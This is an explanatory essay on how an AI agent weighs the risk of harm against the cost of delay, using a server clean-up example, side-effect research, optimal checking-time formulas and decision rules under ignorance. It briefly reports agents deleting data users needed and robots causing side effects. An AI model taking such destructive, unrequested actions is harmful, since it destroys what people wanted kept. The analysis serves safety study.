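# Weighing risk against time when an AI agent knows neither the harm nor the timescale

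## A goal without a timescale or an account of harm

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal set by a person, choosing each step itself. It may read files, run commands, write code or send messages. Every agent has to balance speed against care, because hasty actions can destroy things people wanted to keep, while checking takes time they may not have. This is fairly easy for an agent that knows how much harm its actions could do and how much a delay would matter. Researchers in AI safety and in decision theory, the study of how to choose well, have also worked on the harder case in which the agent knows neither.

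Suppose an administrator tells an agent to "free up space on the server" and adds nothing more. The agent finds a 400-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened for eleven months. It can delete the folder at once, leave it alone, or spend time checking by reading some of the files, searching other programs for references to the folder, or writing to its owner.

The agent cannot tell from the instruction which of these is right. If the disk will fill up in ten minutes and halt the company's orders, and the folder holds old installers that anyone can download again, the agent should delete the folder now, because half an hour of checking would take too long. If the disk has room for another six months and the folder holds the only copy of a laboratory's measurements, a day of checking would do almost no harm, and deleting the folder would be a disaster. The administrator would have typed the same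 six words in both cases, with no deadline and no list of the files that matter. Agents with access to real machines face this choice now, and some have deleted data that their users needed.

### Goals, rewards and policies

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical scores. It usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five elements. States are the situations the agent may be in, such as what is now on the server and who is using it. Actions are what the agent can do. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is meeting its goal; a designer might award one point for each gigabyte freed. The last element is the discount factor, γ, a number between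 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward by γ once for each step the reward is delayed.

A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. It may be random, so that in the same state the agent deletes with probability 0.9 and checks with probability 0.1. The agent's task, in the formulation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, that is, the highest average value of

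r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

An agent built on a language model takes its instructions in plain English and doesn't have to compute such a sum when it acts. Writing the problem as a sum is still useful because it requires a number for everything that matters, which exposes the gaps in "free up space". The instruction specifies neither how many points to subtract for a lost file nor the discount factor γ.

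The choice of γ matters because it stands in for a horizon, meaning how long the agent will go on acting or how long it has to finish. Some problems have a fixed horizon, such as 50 steps. For problems without one, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, since it reflects the timescale over which future rewards remain significant. The effective horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10 steps when γ is 0.9.

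Suppose that freeing the space is worth 100 points, a check takes 30 steps, and the check always finds a safe way to free the same amount. With γ at 0.99, the agent values the delayed reward at 74 points, so it checks whenever the expected harm of deleting now is above 26. With γ at 0.9, the agent values the delayed reward at only 4 points, so it deletes at once unless the expected harm is above 96. The two agents have the same goal and the same beliefs about the files.

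### The vase in the shortest path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known example of what a narrow goal leaves out. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and the designer may be unable to list every such harm. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may accept a great deal of disruption for a tiny gain on its task. Changes to the world that are not part of the goal are called side effects.

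*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible. A vase stands in the shortest path, and going around it takes a little longer. The detour is worth taking if the vase is worth more than the lost seconds. Most people supply both values without noticing, because they know roughly what vases cost and assume that the robot is in no great hurry. The answer changes if the robot is carrying a defibrillator. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) concludes more generally that, to avoid harmful side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it in relation to the importance of its objective.

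Some tasks also can't be done without side effects. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a robot that pushes a box over a rug may dirty the rug. A robot that refused every side effect might never finish its task. Amodei and colleagues suggest that side effects will be bad on average because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. An agent can infer from this that a side effect is probably harmful, but not how harmful it is.

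An action is irreversible if nobody can reasonably undo its effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) illustrates this with a test environment in which a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. On a server, the same command can be reversible or irreversible depending on circumstances. For example, a deleted folder may be recoverable from last night's backup, but only until that backup expires.

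However, an irreversible action is not necessarily wrong. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking the vase with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The server task involves both cases, because the agent has to delete some files permanently, and those files may look just like the ones it should keep.

### Risk and severe ignorance

The agent could manage without knowing what is in the folder if it knew the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past records. Under uncertainty they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Suppose the administrator has logs of 1,000 earlier clean-ups of folders like this one, and in 20 of them someone later needed the files,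 at an average cost of $5,000. The chance of harm is then 2% and the expected harm is $100. Knight held that a measurable uncertainty like this is in effect not an uncertainty.

Without logs or comparable folders, the agent has no usable probabilities for the outcomes of its actions. This is severe ignorance, though terms vary between writers. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, uses "uncertainty" where the agent can still judge probabilities, "ignorance" where it knows nothing about the state of the world, and "ambiguity" where it knows the probabilities only partly.

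The distinction matters because the standard theory of choice multiplies by probabilities. The expected value of an action A is

E(A) = u(C₁)·Pr(s₁) + u(C₂)·Pr(s₂) + … + u(Cₙ)·Pr(sₙ)

where the s terms are the possible states of the world, the C terms are what A leads to in each of them, and u measures how good each result is. The theory recommends the action with the highest sum. An agent that has neither Pr(someone needs the folder) nor a value for the loss cannot compute it. More cautious rules need less information, though they still need some. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a risk-averse agent can replace the full distribution with a set of states that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and then take the action whose worst result within that set is best. The 95% is itself a probability, and it has to come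 from somewhere.

Knight himself wrote that his distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue, because a person turns an opinion into odds and treats them like any other odds. An AI agent can do the same, since a language model will readily produce a percentage for the chance that someone needs the folder. How much to trust that figure depends on the predictor's record. A predictor is calibrated if people turn out to need 5% of the folders to which it assigns 5%. Calibration is not enough, as Simeone points out, because a predictor that ignores all evidence and gives every folder the average rate is perfectly calibrated, even though it assigns the same probability to the laboratory's only data and the old installers.

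The company that runs the agent may be better placed than the agent to judge the risk. If the company has copies of the agent on many servers, a folder that looks unique to one copy is one of thousands to the company. It could record the outcomes and use them to estimate some of the probabilities that a single copy doesn't know. Rare, very large losses would be the last to show up in its records.

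### Ignorance about consequences and ignorance about durations

The server agent knows neither the harm its action would cause nor the timescale. Harm, H, is the loss an action causes to anything the stated goal does not mention. The agent does not know whether anyone needs the folder or how badly losing it would affect them. It also does not know the horizon or the delay cost, c, which is what people lose for each unit of time the agent waits or checks. An agent can know about harm or time without knowing about the other. It may know that the system will go down at six o'clock but nothing about the files, or that every file is irreplaceable but not when anyone wants the space.

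By opening the files, the agent can learn more about the consequences of deleting them, but not about the timescale. Checking also takes time, and the agent does not know how much harm the delay could do. It may spend an hour establishing that the folder was safe to delete, then find out that the delay itself caused harm.

In reinforcement learning, designers usually set the timescale implicitly, through the discount factor γ. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets γ as a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the agent's run ends permanently, with no further reward. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, object that a single γ imposes a timescale that may be wrong and amounts to a belief in a known, constant danger per step. They instead give the agent a distribution over possible levels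 of danger. If that distribution is exponential with mean k, a reward t steps away keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, compared with γᵗ under a fixed γ. This helps an agent that is unsure of the timescale but not one that has no idea of it, because someone still has to choose the distribution and k.

### Two ways of being unable to weigh

This suggests, as a claim to test, that an agent has no basis for choosing a particular balance of speed and care unless it has some idea of both how much harm a mistake could do and how much delay would matter. The formula for the best checking time gives the claim some initial support because it depends on the ratio of these two quantities. But if the agent can move the folder to an empty backup drive as quickly and easily as it can delete it, it should move the folder, and it needs neither estimate to decide this. A rough idea can also be enough. An agent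 that knows only that a check takes two seconds and that the disk will not fill today knows enough to make the check.

Where no such shortcut exists, "unable to weigh" can mean that the agent has no ranking at all: neither deleting nor checking is better, and the two are not equally good either. The agent will still delete, check or do nothing, and some default will determine which, perhaps the order in which the options came up or a habit from training. That default has no connection with the files or the deadline.

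It can also mean that the agent has a ranking which rests on an arbitrary assumption. A classic assumption gives equal probability to every possibility for which the agent has none. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses a small numerical case to show the trouble, and his numbers fit the server. Let deleting now be worth 8 if nobody needs the folder and 2 if someone does, and let checking first be worth 1 and 7. With two equally likely possibilities, deleting averages 5 and checking averages 4. Now let the agent divide "someone needs it" by department:

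| | Nobody needs it | Accounting needs it | Engineering needs it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Check first | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The ranking has flipped, although the agent has learned nothing about the folder. Gustafsson also proves that no rule for choosing under ignorance can satisfy five attractive conditions at once, including that splitting a possibility in two should change nothing. He concludes that every plausible rule has this weakness: splitting a possibility can change its ranking of the options. A rule that compares only worst outcomes avoids this, but it can treat two options as equal when one is never worse than the other and sometimes better. His conclusion holds for anyone who finds that unacceptable.

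*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in working programs. The agents chose between two options, one with a success rate somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a rate between 0.4 and 0.8. To choose, a Bayesian agent needs a prior (a set of starting probabilities) as well as these ranges, and some priors lead it to the first option and others to the second.

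In another of their experiments, the higher-reward option occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points in risky worlds. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started from the correct figure had a catastrophe rate of 4%, while one that started by assuming 1% had a rate of 65%. An agent that guarded against the worst case without assigning the danger a probability also had a rate of 4%. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, this cautious agent fell a median of 39.6 points short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Because the agent does not know which kind of world it is in, it cannot tell whether caution without probabilities will help or lose it many points.

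An agent can adjust its balance between risk and delay as it works. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, propose an agent that plans for bad cases while its beliefs are vague and becomes less cautious as it learns. This approach suits a server agent that can look inside the folder, but it still requires an initial probability distribution over possible environments and time to learn.

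Three other kinds of remedy try to work without the missing numbers. Some penalise impact by subtracting reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world; *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews these proposals. Others make the agent avoid irreversible actions, so that someone can still correct a mistake about the folder. The rest have the agent ask people first. For example, the cleaning robot described by Amodei and colleagues can ask people whether they have lost anything before it throws away a stray object, though it may not be able to ask them often.

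## Why the right amount of care depends on the ratio of harm to delay cost

An agent that knew the harm and the delay cost would need none of these remedies, because it could work out how long to check. Suppose the server agent will delete the 400-gigabyte folder unless it finds a reason not to. Each minute of checking costs c. If the agent deletes files that people need, they lose H. Before any checking, the chance of such a mistake is p₀. Checking lowers that chance at a rate k, so after t minutes it is p₀·e^(−kt). The expected cost of checking for t minutes and then acting is

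c·t + H·p₀·e^(−kt)

The cost of delay rises steadily, while the expected harm falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. At any moment, checking costs c per minute and reduces the expected harm by k·H·p₀·e^(−kt) per minute. The agent should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·H/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k·p₀·H is below c, checking costs more than it saves from the very start, and the best checking time is zero.

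As an invented example, suppose p₀ is 0.1 and k is 0.5 per minute, so the chance of a mistake halves about every 83 seconds.

| Harm (H) | Delay cost per minute (c) | Best checking time | Chance of a mistake after checking | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1 | 7.8 minutes | 0.2% | $9.80 |
| $1,000,000 | $1 | 21.6 minutes | 0.0002% | $23.60 |
| $1,000 | $100 | 0 | 10% | $100 |

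If the harm is a thousand times greater, the agent should check for less than three times as long. When delay costs $100 a minute, the agent should act at once despite a 10% chance of losing $1,000, because checking would save at most $50 a minute.

The harm H and the delay cost c enter the formula only as the ratio H/c, which is the number of minutes of delay that would be as bad as the mistake. The agent therefore only has to judge how long a wait would be as bad as losing the folder, without estimating H or c separately. With these values of p₀ and k, it should act at once if that wait is 20 minutes or less.

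The agent also needs some idea of k, which measures how well its checks work. When H is $1,000 and c is $1, the agent should spend 7.8 minutes on checks. If the checks were ten times less effective, it should spend 32 minutes. If they were a hundred times less effective, it should not check at all, because the checks would no longer be worth the time.

### The same ratio in software testing

Software companies make a similar decision when they choose between testing a program for longer and releasing it. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, give the best release time under a model of bug discovery by Goel and Okumoto:

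t* = (1/b)·ln(a·b·(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

Here a is the expected number of bugs, b is the rate at which testing finds them, c₂ − c₁ is the extra cost of fixing a bug after release, and c₃ is the cost of testing per unit of time. This is the checking-time formula with different letters.

*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a related rule, published by Dalal and Mallows in 1988, that accounts for the number of bugs found so far. The costs also enter this rule only as a ratio. In a simulated example, the program had 1,250 bugs, and finding one before release was worth a fifth of a day of testing. Under the rule, testing stopped after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left. If finding each bug had been worth a whole day, testing would have lasted about 160 days and left about 50 bugs.

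Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, find the same logarithm in a much more general problem, without assuming that the chance of a mistake falls exponentially. A decision maker wants to know which of several hypotheses is true and can choose a different test at each step. The aim is to minimise the expected number of tests plus L times the chance of a wrong answer. L is the penalty for an error measured in tests, so it corresponds to H/c. They prove upper and lower bounds on the lowest achievable total, and for large L both grow in proportion to log L. Roughly, this is because a single test can shift the odds only by a limited factor, and the decision maker should keep testing until the chance of error is about 1/L. Each tenfold increase in L therefore adds about the same number of tests.

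They also say that the decision maker should answer without testing if L times the current chance of error is no more than the cost of one test. Guessing can also be best when there are very many equally likely hypotheses and the penalty is small compared with the number of tests needed to tell them apart.

Their result requires that for any two hypotheses, some test can tell them apart, and that test results are independent given the true hypothesis. These conditions may not hold for the server agent. Reading ten files from the same folder does not amount to ten independent checks, and nothing in the folder will show whether a scientist has another copy at home.

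### How far a rough estimate goes

A rough estimate of H/c is enough here because the best checking time depends on its logarithm, so a tenfold error changes that time by only 4.6 minutes. Suppose the agent knows that delay costs $1 a minute and that the harm is between $1,000 and $1 million. It can check for 21.6 minutes, as if the harm were $1 million. If the harm is really $1,000, this costs about $12 more than the best choice.

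Overestimating the harm is much cheaper than underestimating it. Suppose the true harm is $1,000 and delay costs $1 a minute. An agent that overestimates the harm tenfold raises its expected cost by $2.80 above the minimum. One that underestimates it tenfold acts after 3.2 minutes, with a 2% chance of a mistake remaining, and raises its expected cost by $13.40. With hundredfold errors, the increases are about $7 and $90. An agent unsure of the ratio should therefore lean toward a high estimate, as long as the cost per minute of delay is constant.

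Nagaraju and Fiondella tested a formula for deciding when to release software on a real record of 397 bugs. They set the cost of fixing a bug in advance, at $100 during testing and $15,000 after release, but had to estimate the number of bugs and the rate of discovery as the data came in. The formula first recommended release at time 30,500, far earlier than the true best time of 79,397, and following it would have cost 21% more than the minimum. Waiting until the formula had recommended release about 20 times in a row cut the excess to about 5%, and waiting for 42 cut it to 0.3%. However, this is a single data set, and 42 could be identified as a good number only in hindsight.

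When there is a deadline, delay matters little before it and a great deal after it. If the disk will fill up in ten minutes, an agent that checks for 7.8 minutes will finish in time, but one that overestimates the harm tenfold will check for 12.4 minutes and miss the deadline.

An agent that cannot estimate H/c, the ratio of harm to delay cost, cannot use the formula to choose how long to check. The best checking time is zero when H/c is small and increases without limit as H/c grows, so any checking time is right for some value of H/c.

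### The objection that an agent always has a prior

A Bayesian would say that no agent is ever in this position, because whatever it does, it acts as if it had some ratio of harm to delay in mind. If it checks for 7.8 minutes, it is treating the loss of the folder as equivalent to 1,000 minutes of delay, and if it checks for 12.4 minutes, it is treating the loss as equivalent to 10,000. On this view, the agent should choose the ratio that best fits everything it knows. The view is supported by a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few reasonable-looking conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected value under some set of probabilities.

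The objection is stronger for an agent built on a language model, because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing, including accounts of lost research data, full disks that stopped databases, and deleted installers that nobody missed. It can form a prior about both harms and deadlines from that writing, even if the administrator typed only six words.

Much of this is right. The agent will act on some ratio, and a ratio informed by human experience is better than one chosen at random. But the prior then determines how much care the agent takes. An agent that treats losing the folder as equivalent to ten minutes of delay deletes it at once, while one that treats the loss as equivalent to ten years checks for 25 minutes. Both agents satisfy Savage's conditions equally well, because the conditions require an agent's choices to fit together.

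Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, illustrate this by asking whether all cydophines are abordites. Someone who has no idea what the words mean can assign any probability to this without contradicting themselves, but it would be odd to insist that the number they picked was right. The paper also imagines a health official deciding on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. The official could hardly defend the decision to bereaved parents by citing an arbitrary probability. Gilboa and his co-authors think it more rational to admit ignorance and either follow a default or prepare for the worst case, although they concede that neither is perfectly rational.

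The accuracy of a language model's prior can be measured, at least in simple settings. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, how confident it was that it could answer questions about obscure facts without looking them up. On average, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 62 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted its stated confidence using a set of questions with known results, the gap was 3 points. Larger models may do better, and results for trivia questions may not apply to folders. The adjustment also needed many similar cases with known outcomes, which the server agent lacks.

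The same researchers tested how much an agent's choices depend on its prior. One of three boxes held a prize. The model could open a box to check it, which reduced the prize's value by a known factor, or commit to a box without checking. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is higher than that factor, and otherwise to check it. The model followed this policy in 94% of 100 games when the prompt gave the probabilities, and in 23% when it did not.

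The lower figure mainly reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning, since a model can hardly follow a policy that depends on which box is most likely when it doesn't know which one that is. It also shows how little the agent gained from knowing the penalty for checking without knowing how likely each box was.

Ding and colleagues also studied what agents do when nobody gives them a prior. A model had to read a data file whose format was hidden. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or write code based on a guess and run it. Even after training on examples with many different penalties for these actions, the model always tested before running any code, including when running code carried the smaller penalty. When a separate program estimated the likely format from the file's name, the trained model adjusted its approach to the penalties. This raised the average score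 only from 0.259 to 0.268, so always testing first worked fairly well on these tasks. But the habit doesn't show that an agent has weighed the time testing takes, and it could cause harmful delays on a server with a deadline.

### When the expected harm is infinite

A prior can also leave the agent with no answer. Suppose the agent believes that one mistake in ten would cost more than $100,000, one in a hundred more than $10 million, one in a thousand more than $1 billion, and so on forever. Losses a hundred times larger are only ten times rarer, so the largest losses dominate the average and the expected value of H is infinite.

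The expected cost of checking for t minutes is now infinite for every t, because no finite amount of checking reduces the chance of a mistake to zero. The agent therefore cannot use expected cost to choose between five minutes and five hours. If it instead weighed the expected benefit of one more minute of checking against the $1 cost, it would go on checking forever and never free any space, because that benefit is always infinite.

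Capping H makes the answer finite again. The table below keeps c at $1 a minute and uses the same pattern of losses, but counts any loss above the cap as equal to the cap. It also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful mistake that no check would catch, such as a missing second copy the agent can't ask about.

| Cap on H | Average harm | Best checking time | Expected loss that checking can't prevent |
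|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $62,000 | 16.1 minutes | $6 |
| $1 billion | $2 million | 23.0 minutes | $200 |
| $1 trillion | $63 million | 29.9 minutes | $6,300 |

Raising the cap a thousandfold adds only about seven minutes of checking, but it can change whether the agent should delete the folder at all. If freeing the space is worth $100, the agent should delete the folder under a $1 million cap, where the total expected cost is about $24, but not under a $1 billion cap, where it is about $225. The agent cannot determine which cap is correct from anything it can observe on the server.

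Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that heavy-tailed distributions arise naturally when people must learn about risk from limited data. He uses an artificial example in which future economic growth follows a bell curve, so disasters are extremely rare. If people have to estimate the curve's width from past observations, they should give much more weight to extreme outcomes, however many observations they have. In this model, people should be willing to give up an infinite amount today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption.

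Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming consumption can't fall below a minimum. He bases the minimum on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, which he admits is very uncertain. Raising that amount tenfold lowers the minimum from about 1% of today's consumption to about 0.1%. He warns that with any such limit, the result "depends sensitively upon obscure bounds" that nobody really understands.

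The agent also can't settle how long to check by choosing a prior that favours no particular scale, such as one that gives equal weight to every tenfold range of H/c (10 to 100 minutes, 100 to 1,000, and so on). As Weitzman notes, a prior that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement is improper, meaning that its weights cannot add up to 1. Each tenfold increase in H/c adds 4.6 minutes to the best checking time, and the ranges continue without limit, so the prior gives the agent no more reason to check for five minutes than for five hours.

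The only solution Weitzman accepts is solid prior knowledge that limits the total damage, as when a risk affects only a small part of what a person or society owns. An agent that can reach only one server, and not the backups or other machines, is in roughly that position, and its owner can probably say what the worst loss would be. Giving the agent administrator rights across the whole company would remove that limit. Restricting an agent's permissions therefore makes its decision easier and its mistakes smaller.

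### How ignorant real agents are

Many automated systems don't have to estimate the ratio, because their designers have already chosen it. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) gives the example of self-driving cars. One camera may detect a pedestrian whom another can't yet see. Combining the two views takes time, and a car that waits too long for certainty may hit someone, so engineers decide how accurate the combined picture must be before the car acts. Cooper and Levy want regulators to be able to inspect that decision, because it affects public safety and manufacturers now make it largely out of public view.

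Training can also set the balance. *CaRT* (2025) trains language models to weigh accuracy against the downside of asking more questions, for example in medical diagnosis, and to decide at each step whether to keep gathering information or give a final answer. Designers who penalise an agent's impact make a similar choice when they set the penalty weight, which stands in for H/c.

A general-purpose agent on a server has a harder decision, because nobody has chosen a ratio for this folder on this machine. But it can check how much disk space is left with a command that takes about a second. If the disk has 40 gigabytes free and is filling at one gigabyte a day, the agent probably has weeks, and an hour's delay for checking will matter very little. It can also learn something about the harm from file names and access records. Its general knowledge of time is less certain, and researchers have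 separately measured how well language models judge durations.

Ignorance about the ratio is therefore a matter of degree. It is greatest when the agent has little evidence, as with a rare and very large loss or a deadline that only the administrator knows. If the administrator needs the space for a demonstration at noon, the agent cannot learn this by inspecting the disk.

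## Decision rules for choosing without probabilities

An agent that cannot estimate how large the harm would be relative to the loss from delay may still be able to list the possible outcomes and how good or bad each would be. Around 1950, economists and statisticians proposed several rules for choosing an action from such a list without probabilities. Savage's example of the problem is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add the egg to the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to check it, which leaves a saucer to wash. The server agent can similarly delete the folder now, do nothing, or check first, but unlike the cook, it doesn't know whether it has time to check.

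The numbers in the table below are invented. "Harmful" means someone needs the files, and "urgent" means the disk is about to fill up. Every payoff is relative to doing nothing, which therefore always scores 0.

| | Harmless, urgent | Harmless, not urgent | Harmful, urgent | Harmful, not urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 100 | 40 | −60 | −60 |
| Check first | −4 | 36 | −4 | −4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

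Deleting a folder that nobody needs gains 100 points if the disk is about to fill up and 40 if it isn't. Deleting one that someone needs results in a net loss of 60 points. Checking first loses 4 points and always reveals whether anyone needs the files, but if the disk is about to fill up, the check takes too long for the freed space to be useful.

### Four rules and three answers

Under the maximin rule, which Sinn (1980) credits to the statistician Abraham Wald, the agent picks the option whose worst payoff is best. The worst payoffs are −60 for deleting, −4 for checking and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. It would do the same with almost any folder, because deleting could always hurt someone and checking always has some downside.

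Jürg Niehans and Savage proposed minimax regret. The regret of an option in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

| | Harmless, urgent | Harmless, not urgent | Harmful, urgent | Harmful, not urgent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
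| Check first | 104 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 104 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

This agent deletes the folder at once. If it instead gives the four states equal probabilities, the average payoffs are 5 for deleting, 6 for checking and 0 for doing nothing, so it checks first.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951, for cases where the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The agent chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and, in the notation of *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), gives each option the score

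α·(best payoff) + (1 − α)·(worst payoff)

The weight α expresses how optimistic the agent is. Deleting scores 160α − 60, checking scores 40α − 4, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent does nothing if α is below 0.1, checks if α is between 0.1 and about 0.47, and deletes if α is higher. The folder and the disk provide no evidence about the right α. The economist Ken Binmore argues that any weights other than equal ones would be irrational. Equal weights mean an α of 0.5, which gives deleting a score of 20 and checking a score of 16, so the agent would delete.

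These rules need no probabilities, but most still depend on the size of the harm. Suppose the loss from deleting needed files is 600 points instead of 60. The largest regret from deleting is then 600, and an agent that minimises regret does nothing. In this table, such an agent deletes only if the loss is below 100, the value of the space in an emergency, so it is still comparing harm with the loss from delay. Under Hurwicz's rule, the α needed for deletion rises from 0.47 to 0.90. With equal probabilities, the agent still checks, but it would delete if the loss were below 58. Only maximin gives the same answer whatever the size of the loss.

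### Why no rule meets every reasonable condition

Each of the four rules breaks at least one condition that sounds hard to reject, so requiring a rule to satisfy every such condition would eliminate all four.

An option the agent does not take should not change its choice among the others, but minimising the largest regret can break this rule. Suppose the agent finds it can order a second backup of the folder, which frees no space. Ordering it gains 50 points if someone needs the files and loses 10 if nobody does. The best available payoff in the harmful states is now 50, so the largest regret from deleting rises from 60 to 110. The largest regret is also 110 for ordering the backup, 104 for checking and 100 for doing nothing. The agent therefore switches from deleting to doing nothing, even though it doesn't order the backup.

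A bonus that the agent receives whatever it does should not affect its choice either. Suppose the files are needed only if the company has won a research contract, which is worth 100 points regardless of what happens to the folder. Adding 100 to every payoff in the harmful columns makes the worst payoff 40 for deleting, −4 for checking and 0 for doing nothing, so a maximin agent now deletes the folder.

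Hurwicz's rule has the same weakness, so the choice of zero point matters here. The original table measures payoffs against doing nothing. If the agent instead measures them against a day on which the disk doesn't fill up, every payoff in the urgent columns falls by 100. The agent then deletes only if α is above 0.93, instead of 0.47, although the options and their consequences are the same.

Giving every state equal probability avoids both problems, but splitting a state can change the ranking of the options, as in Gustafsson's example. If the agent splits "harmless and urgent" according to whether log files or customer orders are filling the disk, deleting averages 24 and checking averages 4, so it deletes. Merging states can also change the ranking. The agent's original decision to check depended on counting the harmful case twice, in two identical columns. If it combines them, deleting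 averages about 27 and checking about 9, so it deletes.

The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied which conditions each rule satisfies, and his results appeared in a book in 1954. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates his theorem that equal probabilities is the only rule to satisfy all of these:

- The ranking of two options does not depend on which other options are available.
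- The agent never chooses an option when another is better in every state.
- Relabelling the states makes no difference.
- Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state makes no difference.

Since equal probabilities is sensitive to splitting a state in two, no rule can satisfy these four conditions and also be unaffected by splitting.

A case with two states shows why. One option yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another yields 3 and 7. Because labels make no difference, 8 and 2 is as good as 2 and 8. Subtracting 2 from both options in the first state and 7 from both in the second reduces the comparison of 2 and 8 with 3 and 7 to one of 0 and 1 with 1 and 0. These differ only in their labels, so they are equally good, and so were the original options. The same steps work for any two options with the same total, so only the total can matter. But the totals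 change if the agent counts a state twice.

People disagree about which condition to give up. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) favours equal probabilities, mainly because it treats independence from added options as especially important. Dropping the condition about added amounts does not avoid Gustafsson's impossibility theorem if one still insists that an option is better when it is never worse and sometimes better.

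Gustafsson also considers whether there is a correct way to divide the states. Perhaps the agent should separate two states only if some possible option would have different results in them. That would keep the two harmful columns apart, because moving the folder to another drive would be worth more when the disk is nearly full. But some conceivable option would have different results in almost any two states, so the list of states would become enormous. Considering only the available options would keep the list short, but then adding an option could change the ranking of the others.

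### When only the best and worst outcomes count

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, a paper first published in 1972, kept the condition about splitting states. By complete ignorance they mean that no prior information singles out any state, and they do not assume a fixed list of states. In Maskin's statement of their theorem, a rule has to meet four conditions:

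- If the agent loses some options but at least one of the best remains, the best options are now exactly those of the old best ones that are left.
- Relabelling the states makes no difference.
- Removing a duplicate state makes no difference.
- If an option is among the best, so is any other available option that is at least as good in every state.

They proved that the rules meeting these conditions are exactly those that rank options only by their best and worst payoffs and never rank an option lower when either of those payoffs improves. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule are both such rules.

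*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof that works with payoffs like the server agent's. In a case with three states, one option pays 100 in the first and −60 in the other two, while another pays −60 in the first and 100 in the other two. Each option pays the same in the second and third states, so the agent can merge them. The first option then pays 100 and −60, and the second pays −60 and 100. They are equally good because only the state labels differ. A third option that pays 100, 40 and −60 is at least as good as one that pays 100, −60 and −60, and no better than one that pays 100, 100 and −60. Those last two are equally good, since they are the original two options with the states relabelled, so the 40 makes no difference.

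An uncomfortable consequence is that if the agent lists 100 people who might own the folder, a deletion that would go wrong for one of them ranks equally with a deletion that would go wrong for 99, provided the best and worst payoffs are the same. A defender can reply that the count means nothing under complete ignorance, since the agent could have drawn up the list differently. The writer who simplified the proof likes Hurwicz's approach but finds the restriction to best and worst cases too severe. A reader commenting on the proof suggests that the restriction is unavoidable, because someone who won't assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the cases in between.

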